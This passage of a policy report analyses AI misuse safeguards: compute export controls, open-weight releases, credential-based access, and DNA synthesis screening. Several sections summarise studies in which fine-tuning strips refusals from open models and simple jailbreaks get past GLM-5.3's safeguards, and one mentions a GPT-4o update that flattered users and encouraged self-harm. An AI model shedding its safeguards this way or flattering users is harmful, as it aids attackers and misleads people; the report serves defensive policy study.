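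The outcome was therefore different content safeguards and a closer relationship with the developer, and foreigners regained access without any check on nationality. But according to the technology site Noqta, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality.

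### Smuggling, front companies and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because smugglers hide their shipments. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the highest recent estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips, about as many as IFP thought the January rule could allow legally. An earlier SemiAnalysis article described the usual route, in which buyers in unrestricted countries re-exported chips to China.

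Intermediary companies make this harder to stop. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. American banks have struggled with customers who hide behind shell companies, which is why Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to identify beneficial owners. MiniMax, an AI developer, has also used a shell company. A supplier that checks only the name on the contract would not learn that the customer is a front company or who owns it.

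Renting chips was even easier, because until November it was usually legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy the chips. For example, the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Under the November rule, that is roughly seven times the limit, so a similar deal would now need a licence.

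AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. This suggests that data centre operators are taking the rule seriously, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers have less compute. Some may be waiting for licences, and others may turn to domestic or smuggled chips. Egan and Heim had warned that a complete ban on cloud access would lose American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers. The November rule is narrower, but the same concern applies.

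### Cheaper training

Better methods weaken compute controls without any evasion. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is the best-known example. Its technical report says that it used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is about one-thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold, although V3 competed with some of the best models of its day. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H200 at arithmetic. A company that rented 760 H200s, just within the new limit, could repeat the run in about five months. A run of 10^26 operations on the same chips would take around ten years.

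V3 is now two years old and far behind the leading models, so the limit still restricts what a company can train. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, a model that takes 8 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^26 in two years. Distillation from a stronger model can reduce the compute needed further.

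A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models as training required less computing power, and it would cover more ordinary companies as they bought more chips. Regulators can lower the threshold to catch those models or raise it to exempt those companies, but they can't do both, which is a good reason to add a test based on the company.

### What a count of chips can establish

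The best guarantee is an upper limit on computation, because a chip can't do more operations than its top speed allows. If a customer rents 760 H200s for 30 days, the chips can do at most about 4 × 10^24 operations, too few to train a model that needs 10^26. Unlike a classifier's judgement, this conclusion doesn't depend on the wording of a request or on the customer's honesty.

A check on cloud customers covers only the chips that someone counts. A customer may also rent from another provider, own chips or use smuggled ones. Large AI companies often have their own data centres, which the check doesn't cover unless the law also requires the companies to report on themselves. With good records and cooperation between countries, a government could make a very large secret training run difficult and expensive, but it couldn't rule one out, especially in a country that makes its own chips.

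Controls on training compute guarantee almost nothing about how people use a model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model the size of V3 would need about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and its training compute would be enough for about 44 billion such answers. One misused answer about a virus would take far too little compute to show up in a cloud company's records. Any decision on licensing the training run would also have come long before anyone asked the question.

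## What happens to both kinds of safeguard when model weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer receives users' requests and can't withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the copies.

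| Safeguard on a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Works only if the user chooses to run one |
| Account monitoring and bans | Gone, because there is no account |
| Identity check, trusted access | Gone, or limited to the first download, since anyone with the file can pass it on |
| Text watermark | Depends on the software that picks the tokens, which the user controls |
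| Refusals | Included, but removable |
| Knowledge left out of training | Still missing until someone supplies it |
| Updates and withdrawal | Reach only the people who accept them |
| Terms of use | Still apply in law, as a licence |

Some users will choose to keep a classifier. A hospital that builds a chatbot on an open model has good reasons to screen what patients type, and a company that hosts open models for others can check its customers. But an attacker can pick a host that does neither, or run the model privately. Protections outside the model, such as patched software and DNA order screening, work as before.

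### How easily refusals come off

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to their own work. It can also remove refusals, since refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They graded each answer from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

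Five of the models had extra defences designed to make safeguards harder to undo. Their inventors often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which independent testers found that the best withstood several hundred. Their own study is limited because most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and because a convincing answer about a weapon isn't necessarily correct.

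Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the hospital might lose some of them without noticing.

Attackers may not need to retrain a model whose safeguards were weak to begin with. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, can build complete software exploits by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the UK's AI Security Institute also found that safeguards on other open models barely interfered with its tests, as reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

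### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer could instead try to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. For most of the training, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of all documents. In one version, they ran the documents flagged for the final stage through a small classifier and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

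On the harder of two tests of biothreat-related knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps, to try to teach them the missing material. The filtered models largely resisted this training, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences.

That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The result is good evidence that cheap attempts to restore the knowledge would fail, but a well-funded group could spend thousands of times more.

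The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. *Circuit breaking*, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped here. But no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that if an attacker can easily find the documents, the model may add little to what the attacker could do alone.

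It isn't clear how well filtering works for much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew, but warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective. They interpret the evidence as showing that removing a whole scientific field protects more durably than removing a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge.

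### What legitimate holders lose

Removing a whole field from the training data also makes the model less useful, most of all to people who work in that field. The developer filters the data before the model has any users, so it can choose what to remove based only on content. A vaccine researcher and an attacker therefore download a model with the same gaps.

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, but they left virology out of their general tests because it overlapped with what they had removed. Their result therefore doesn't show how the removal affects a virologist's use of the model. She could try to retrain the model on virology, but its resistance to retraining would hinder her as well as an attacker. She could also supply published papers as context, which an attacker can do too.

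A filtered model cannot restore the missing knowledge for verified users only, but a hosted provider can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of dual-use material that only trusted users can reach. This would be a d(x, a) rule, and it works only while the provider controls both the service and the database.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A hosted safeguard can withhold a capability only until an open model has it too. The usual way to estimate this delay is to take an open model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

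Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) estimates the gap using an index that combines many tests. The leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's July study cover cybersecurity alone. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) adds a comparison using simulated networks that the model had to attack.

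| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three simulated networks | About 5 months, from release dates |

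The measured lag between closed and open models depends on the date and the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure has risen by a day every day since. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had the capability for some time before that.

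### How long a hosted safeguard can withhold a capability

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could do the same. The restriction therefore gave defenders about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Whether that was enough depends on how many of those vulnerabilities the software's owners fixed in time.

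The length of the delay is much less certain for biology. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, and none of the estimates in the table measures how much models help with pathogens.

Once an open model is as capable as a hosted model such as Fable 5.2, the hosted model's safeguards prevent less harm, because an attacker it refuses can switch to the open one. Users who stay with the hosted model have legitimate requests wrongly blocked just as often as before. Anthropic's cyber rules partly account for this by treating a software flaw as lower-risk when other widely available models can find it.

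Switching still takes some money and skill. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of ten H200s. Renting those would cost about $20 an hour, and ten chips are far below the threshold for controls on computing power. AISI found that the open models it tested were also cheaper to use than comparable closed ones. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

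### Licences and the House chairs' report

Licences are the one actor-targeted measure that remains after the weights are downloaded. Epoch AI labels open models "unrestricted" if their licences allow almost any use by anyone, and "restricted use" if they set conditions. A licence can forbid weapons work, but to enforce it the developer has to learn of a breach, find the person responsible and sue them in a court that can enforce the judgment. A large company will usually comply because it is easy to find and has money to lose, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to commit a serious crime.

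The most prominent recent proposal to limit who may use open models also concerns companies. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models (announced in House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

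Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the chairs' 12 recommendations. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

The proposed ban is a d(x, a) rule, where *x* is the model's country of origin and *a* is the contractor or infrastructure operator. Its main purpose is to protect American users from hidden flaws and from dependence on Chinese suppliers, and it would not stop a hacker from using GLM-5.3. It could work reasonably well on companies that depend on government contracts, but enforcement would be difficult even for them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a model can pass into other products under a new name, so a supplier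 may not know what it is selling.

The chairs also say that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The measurements support this only weakly. Fasano and colleagues' comparison puts GLM-5.3 about five months behind, and Barry puts it at six to seven. The level of capability that arrives after this lag has changed more than the lag itself.

Hosted safeguards may affect the lag itself. According to the report, much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation from American models. If so, a provider that catches distillation early delays the open models that would make its other safeguards less useful. The chairs don't show how large this effect is, and Chinese developers have strong researchers of their own.

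### The arguments over publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the state of the art. Users also depend less on a few firms. When the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, its customers lost the model that day, but users who have saved a model's weights can keep running it after its developer withdraws it.

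Defenders can also use open models, including defenders whom a hosted classifier wrongly blocks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

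The main argument for restricting open weights is that their release can't be reversed. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can tighten the classifiers or shut the model down. A developer that publishes the weights has to judge the danger correctly before release. A *staged release* helps somewhat, because the developer offers the model as a hosted service and watches for misuse before publishing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available for only a few weeks before its weights came out, which left little time to discover a rare but serious problem.

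GLM-5.3 has become a test of how much harm follows when model weights are public. Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October. He largely stands by his view that such models speed up existing trouble rather than cause a disaster, but says he is nervous about it and isn't a cybersecurity expert. He also notes that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack.

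Even if Lambert is right about software, the argument applies poorly to biology. A company can patch a flaw within days and restore its data from a backup, but protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer. A model that substantially helped someone make such a virus could therefore do far more damage before people were protected. This is a good reason to set a stricter standard for publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological capabilities than for models that are merely good at finding bugs.

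## How do the errors change when content and person are checked together?

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can make each answer depend on both the question and the person asking. Trusted access programmes already do this for cybersecurity and biology. Wybitul's 2025 proposal, a general design for such systems, borrows from access control in computer security, where a file opens only for users with the right permission.

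### A credential for each category of content

The proposed system works in five steps:

1. The provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. They choose a credential for each category.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the matching credential.
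5. If the user has it, the system releases the answer. Otherwise it refuses and names the credential the user needs. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange for closer review instead of refusing.

In Wybitul's pathogen biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, but CRISPR gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. The vaccine researcher would show her certificate once and then get full answers. An attacker asking the same question would have to obtain a certificate first, and clever wording wouldn't get around that requirement.

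The categories have to be finer than those in existing rules. Biosafety levels grade whole organisms, whereas a provider would have to grade separate pieces of knowledge about an organism. Wybitul finds some encouragement in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Fine categories also help against attackers who split a project into ordinary questions, because the provider can restrict one part that the project requires. This doesn't work if the general public needs every part too.

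### The two error rates with a credential

In the invented example from the content-only argument, a provider received 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 were malicious. Suppose that all 100 fall into one category, along with 9,900 legitimate requests, and that both groups ask exactly the same questions there. Let c_L be the share of legitimate users who hold a valid credential and c_M the share of attackers who do. If everyone sends the same number of requests and the classifier recognises all of them, then

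α = 1 − c_L and β = c_M,

so

**α + β = 1 − (c_L − c_M).**

This has the same form as the error bound for content-only rules, except that the total variation distance between the two groups' credentials, c_L − c_M, replaces the distance between their content, which is zero here.

If 80% of legitimate users and 2% of attackers hold the credential, the rule blocks 20% of legitimate users and admits 2% of attackers. A content-only rule that admitted the same share of attackers would have to block at least 98% of legitimate users. If 30% of attackers hold the credential, the combined rule still blocks 20% of legitimate users but admits 30% of attackers.

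| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked, out of 9,900 | Malicious requests admitted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Credential, held by 2% of attackers | 1,980 | 2 |
| Content only, same miss rate | 9,702 | 2 |
| Credential, held by 30% of attackers | 1,980 | 30 |
| Content only, same miss rate | 6,930 | 30 |

The credential rule beats the content-only rule in both cases, but it still lets 30 malicious requests through, which might be too many for a category that could help someone start a pandemic.

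The gain depends on how hard it is to get the credential by fraud. Stricter checks keep out more attackers with forged papers or stolen accounts, but they don't stop attackers who earned the credential honestly. The share of attackers who hold a credential, c_M, also changes over time. If a black market in verified accounts appears, c_M could rise from 2% to 30% without any change to the provider's rules.

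Stricter checks usually exclude some honest users too. Suppose a harder test cuts c_M from 30% to 2% but also cuts c_L from 80% to 50%. The sum of the two error rates rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. The harder test is still much better if one admitted attacker does far more damage than one refused researcher.

### Is this strictly better than refusing everyone?

Wybitul claims that access controls can be "a strict improvement" wherever a provider would otherwise refuse. The provider asks for verification only in those cases, so a legitimate user can either accept the refusal or verify and get an answer. He argues that this need not reduce safety, because the provider can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

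The claim holds for legitimate users, who gain an option and lose nothing. It doesn't quite hold for safety, because excluding an overwhelming majority of attackers still lets some through. In the example, refusing everyone admits no malicious requests. The credential rule serves 7,920 legitimate requests but also admits two malicious ones if 2% of attackers hold the credential, or 30 if 30% do. That is 3,960 or 264 legitimate answers for each malicious one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one malicious answer does compared with the good of one legitimate answer.

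In practice, refusal policies also miss some harmful requests, because people find jailbreaks. An attacker who gets in with a credential leaves a name, though perhaps a false one, while someone who uses a jailbreak may be anonymous. Wybitul counts these records as a benefit, but they also expose the honest majority of users to a risk of surveillance and leaks. The proposal is therefore a trade-off, though probably an improvement for most dual-use content.

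### The estimate that 0.85% of queries would be affected

Access controls can also apply to content that a model now gives to anyone. This makes splitting a project harder, but it inconveniences people who previously needed no credential. Wybitul argues that the inconvenience can be small. He imagines a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every query about pathogens, and estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. He treats this as an upper limit because a real system would be more selective.

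The estimate comes from one million anonymised conversations on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "microb", "viral" or "protei", excluding some false matches such as "agric". The fragments also include "neuro" and "cell", which match plenty of work unrelated to pathogens. But they would miss a topic named "vaccine development" or "pandemic planning", and the sample leaves out companies that use the model through the API, including drug developers. The figure is therefore a rough estimate, and not really an upper limit.

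A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98%. Fable 5 provides a rough check on the scale of that figure. Its launch classifiers blocked nearly all biology and some other subjects, and fewer than 5% of early sessions fell back to the weaker model.

The share of users who have to verify could be much larger than the share of queries that trigger verification. If pathogen questions were spread evenly across users, someone with 100 conversations would have a 57% chance of facing the check at least once (1 − 0.9915^100). In practice the questions cluster among biologists and students, so fewer people would face the check, but they would face it repeatedly. A credential suits this pattern because they can verify once and reuse it. Wybitul puts the price of an ordinary identity check at under $2 per user, but a biosafety certification takes far more effort.

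### When the classifier misses the category

The system asks for a credential only after the classifier has recognised the content. Let s be the share of malicious requests that it recognises. The rest go through without any check on the person, so

**β = (1 − s) + s × c_M.**

If the classifier recognises 90% of malicious requests and 2% of attackers hold the credential, the miss rate is 11.8%. A credential that no attacker could obtain would lower it only to 10%. Improving the classifier to recognise 99% of malicious requests would lower it to about 3%, even with the original credential. Attackers without a credential have good reason to disguise their questions, so the classifier may well recognise a smaller share of their requests than it did in the developer's tests.

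The simplest of the three ways Wybitul considers to recognise restricted content is to train a separate model for each kind of user, without the knowledge restricted for that user. This is robust but could mean maintaining dozens of models. A provider could instead adapt its existing classifiers quickly, but a classifier much weaker than the main model may miss restricted content in a disguised exchange.

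Wybitul's own suggestion is a single model that stores each restricted subject in its own small module. When a question needs virology, the virology module switches on, which triggers the credential check. An attacker who stopped the module from switching on would avoid the check but also lose access to the virology knowledge. This would neatly solve the problem of missed categories, but Wybitul describes it as entirely theoretical.

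### How DNA suppliers combine the two checks

Companies that make DNA to order have checked content and customer together for much longer than AI companies have. Private efforts to prevent misuse began after researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An industry consortium in 2009 and the US health department in 2010 recommended checking both the sequence and the customer (EBRC, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem*, 2025).

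Software first checks whether a DNA order contains a *sequence of concern*, a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the software flags the order, staff follow up, often by asking for proof that the customer's institution is genuine and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. They report orders they can't clear. The supplier can hold an order during these enquiries, as a chip exporter can.

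The American rules have recently become stricter. Under the 2024 framework, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarised it, suppliers attested to their own compliance and verified the legitimacy of customers who ordered sequences of concern. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers that meet these conditions, set out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*:

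- They submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They verify their customers.
- They report flagged orders.
- They keep records for at least eight years.

The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Except for limited offline use, these machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the institution.

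NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier may screen everyone for convenience, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the rules to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting such legislation, which FAI announced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

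Specialists welcomed the November policy but found gaps in it, according to interviews with the journal *Science* relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that someone could order short pieces from several suppliers. This is the linkage problem again, since each supplier knows only its own part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that someone could alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

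Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts by the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep their American customers.

### A test of suppliers, and proteins that screening missed

In the best-known test of these checks, Esvelt (2024) and his team, with the FBI's approval, placed lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers. The buyer gave a false name and affiliation and didn't work on influenza, but 36 of the suppliers shipped DNA. UNMC quotes the team's conclusion that nearly all screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject the disguised orders.

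*AI Bioweapons* (Miller, 2026) reports that only one of the 38 companies spotted a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. This is an example of the missed-category problem. Demanding better documents for flagged orders would have made almost no difference, because so few companies flagged the order. A check on every customer might have exposed the false affiliation whether or not the software flagged the sequence. The November 2026 policy lists customer verification as a separate duty, which should help if suppliers take it seriously.

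The test is three years old, so it is weak evidence about current screening. Under the new policy, NIST will run similar tests itself on both screeners and suppliers.

An attacker needs only one lenient supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain that the funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If each supplier independently caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who tried ten suppliers would have a 65% chance of getting past at least one. But about nine of the ten would notice something wrong, so stopping the attacker would depend largely on whether they report it and how quickly the authorities compare the reports. Sentinel Bio also wants suppliers' disclosures to be vague enough that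 attackers can't tell which company is weakest.

AI can make the sequence check less reliable. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. A 2025 study in *Science*, by researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere, found that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software then in use. The tools' developers then patched them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four patched tools, in which the AI-designed sequences were also split into smaller pieces. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

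These results for the tools are encouraging, but they cover only the kinds of disguise the researchers tried. Horvitz himself says it is urgent to develop other screening approaches. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one candidate, SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A watermark could give a supplier useful evidence about where a design came from, though, as with text, a missing watermark would mean little.

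Access to the *Science* study's own data also requires a credential check. Microsoft and IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, release the riskier material in tiers because it could help someone design sequences that evade screening. Editors and reviewers usually expect open data, so the scientists made a real concession by restricting it.

### Checking access to a whole tool

Wybitul would check each answer, but a developer can also check people before they use a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) proposes this for AI systems trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. It grades each tool by how much it could help with misuse, then sets conditions for two forms of access.

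| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Hosted access gets the easier conditions because the developer can watch for unusual use and keep its safeguards in place.

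To show that they are identifiable and legitimate, users might only need to confirm an email address and an affiliation. To show that they have a reason to use the tool, they might need a video call or government ID, along with publications in the field. For a specific project, the developer might check the grant documents or call a colleague. Carter and Butchello modelled these steps on customer screening by DNA suppliers, who often require more for a flagged order than the framework's highest level does. That seems reasonable, since suppliers ship physical material and a software tool produces only designs.

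The framework's example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how variants function. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would be at the lowest risk level. Most tools fall between these, and there is no established way to grade them. Many academic developers lack the staff to check users year after year, so the framework recommends shared platforms.

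In the safeguard notation, this is a d(x, a) rule in which *x* is the tool instead of a request. Users can't avoid the credential check by rewording a question, so the missed-category problem mostly disappears at the point of entry. But a tool assigned too low a risk level exposes everything it can do, and a user who passes the check can ask for anything the tool offers, so controls on individual requests are still useful after entry.

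Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose combining checks on users and outputs. Research institutions would vouch for their own staff, software would screen the outputs, and the host would monitor whether a user's behaviour fits the research they declared, which makes the declaration more useful. Designing proteins from human viruses, for example, would stand out if a crop scientist started doing it, but not if a virologist did. Feldman et al. argue that software can't yet predict the function of a new protein reliably enough for output screening to work alone.

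### Giving defenders access first

A provider can also change who gets access over time. In cybersecurity, giving defenders access first gives them a chance to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies this with an economic model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach.

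An invented example shows why a head start helps. Suppose the software has 100 flaws and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. He then has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the bank repairs 80 flaws before he gets access, that chance falls to 18%.

To give the bank a reason to use its head start fully, Gans combines the period of exclusive access with liability, the share of the harm from a breach that the bank must pay for. More liability makes the bank search harder, but an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. It can therefore be best to make the bank liable for only part of the harm. A longer head start never lowers the best level of liability, and a long enough one makes full liability best.

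A long head start also delays everyone else's access to the model. When that delay is harmful, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better, and in some conditions the developer should release the model immediately or withhold it. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances, though not necessarily with a longer head start.

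These results depend on keeping the attacker out during the head start. In practice, credentials leak, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from its first day showed. The results also depend on defenders being able to repair what they find. That is fairly realistic for a bank's software, but a weakness in a cryptographic method used worldwide could take years to fix.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced such a case in December 2026. Their models had helped find cryptographic weaknesses, which the companies reported to the US government and described as no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies announced no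 pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The restriction applies to a small set of documents and the people allowed to read them, so it should be fairly easy to enforce. Model safeguards are more difficult because cryptographers routinely try to break codes to learn which ones are safe, and an attacker may ask a model for the same analysis. A content-only safeguard would block some of the people working on replacements unless the companies add a credential for them.

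Neither measure stops someone else from finding the same weaknesses with a different model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The restriction gives defenders a head start only until someone else finds the weaknesses, and the two companies can't know when that will be.

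## Whom do identity-based safeguards wrongly exclude, and what do they cost?

Under actor-targeted rules, providers judge people by documents and categories, such as a passport, an employer or a country, because they can't observe people's intentions. A provider that requires a biosafety certificate would refuse a careful vaccine researcher who lacks one, even if her purpose is good.

An average error rate can hide the people who bear most of the errors. In the invented example of a combined rule, 80% of legitimate users held the credential, so the rule blocked 20% of them. Let w_i be group i's share of legitimate users, and c_i the share of that group with the credential. Then

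α = Σ w_i (1 − c_i).

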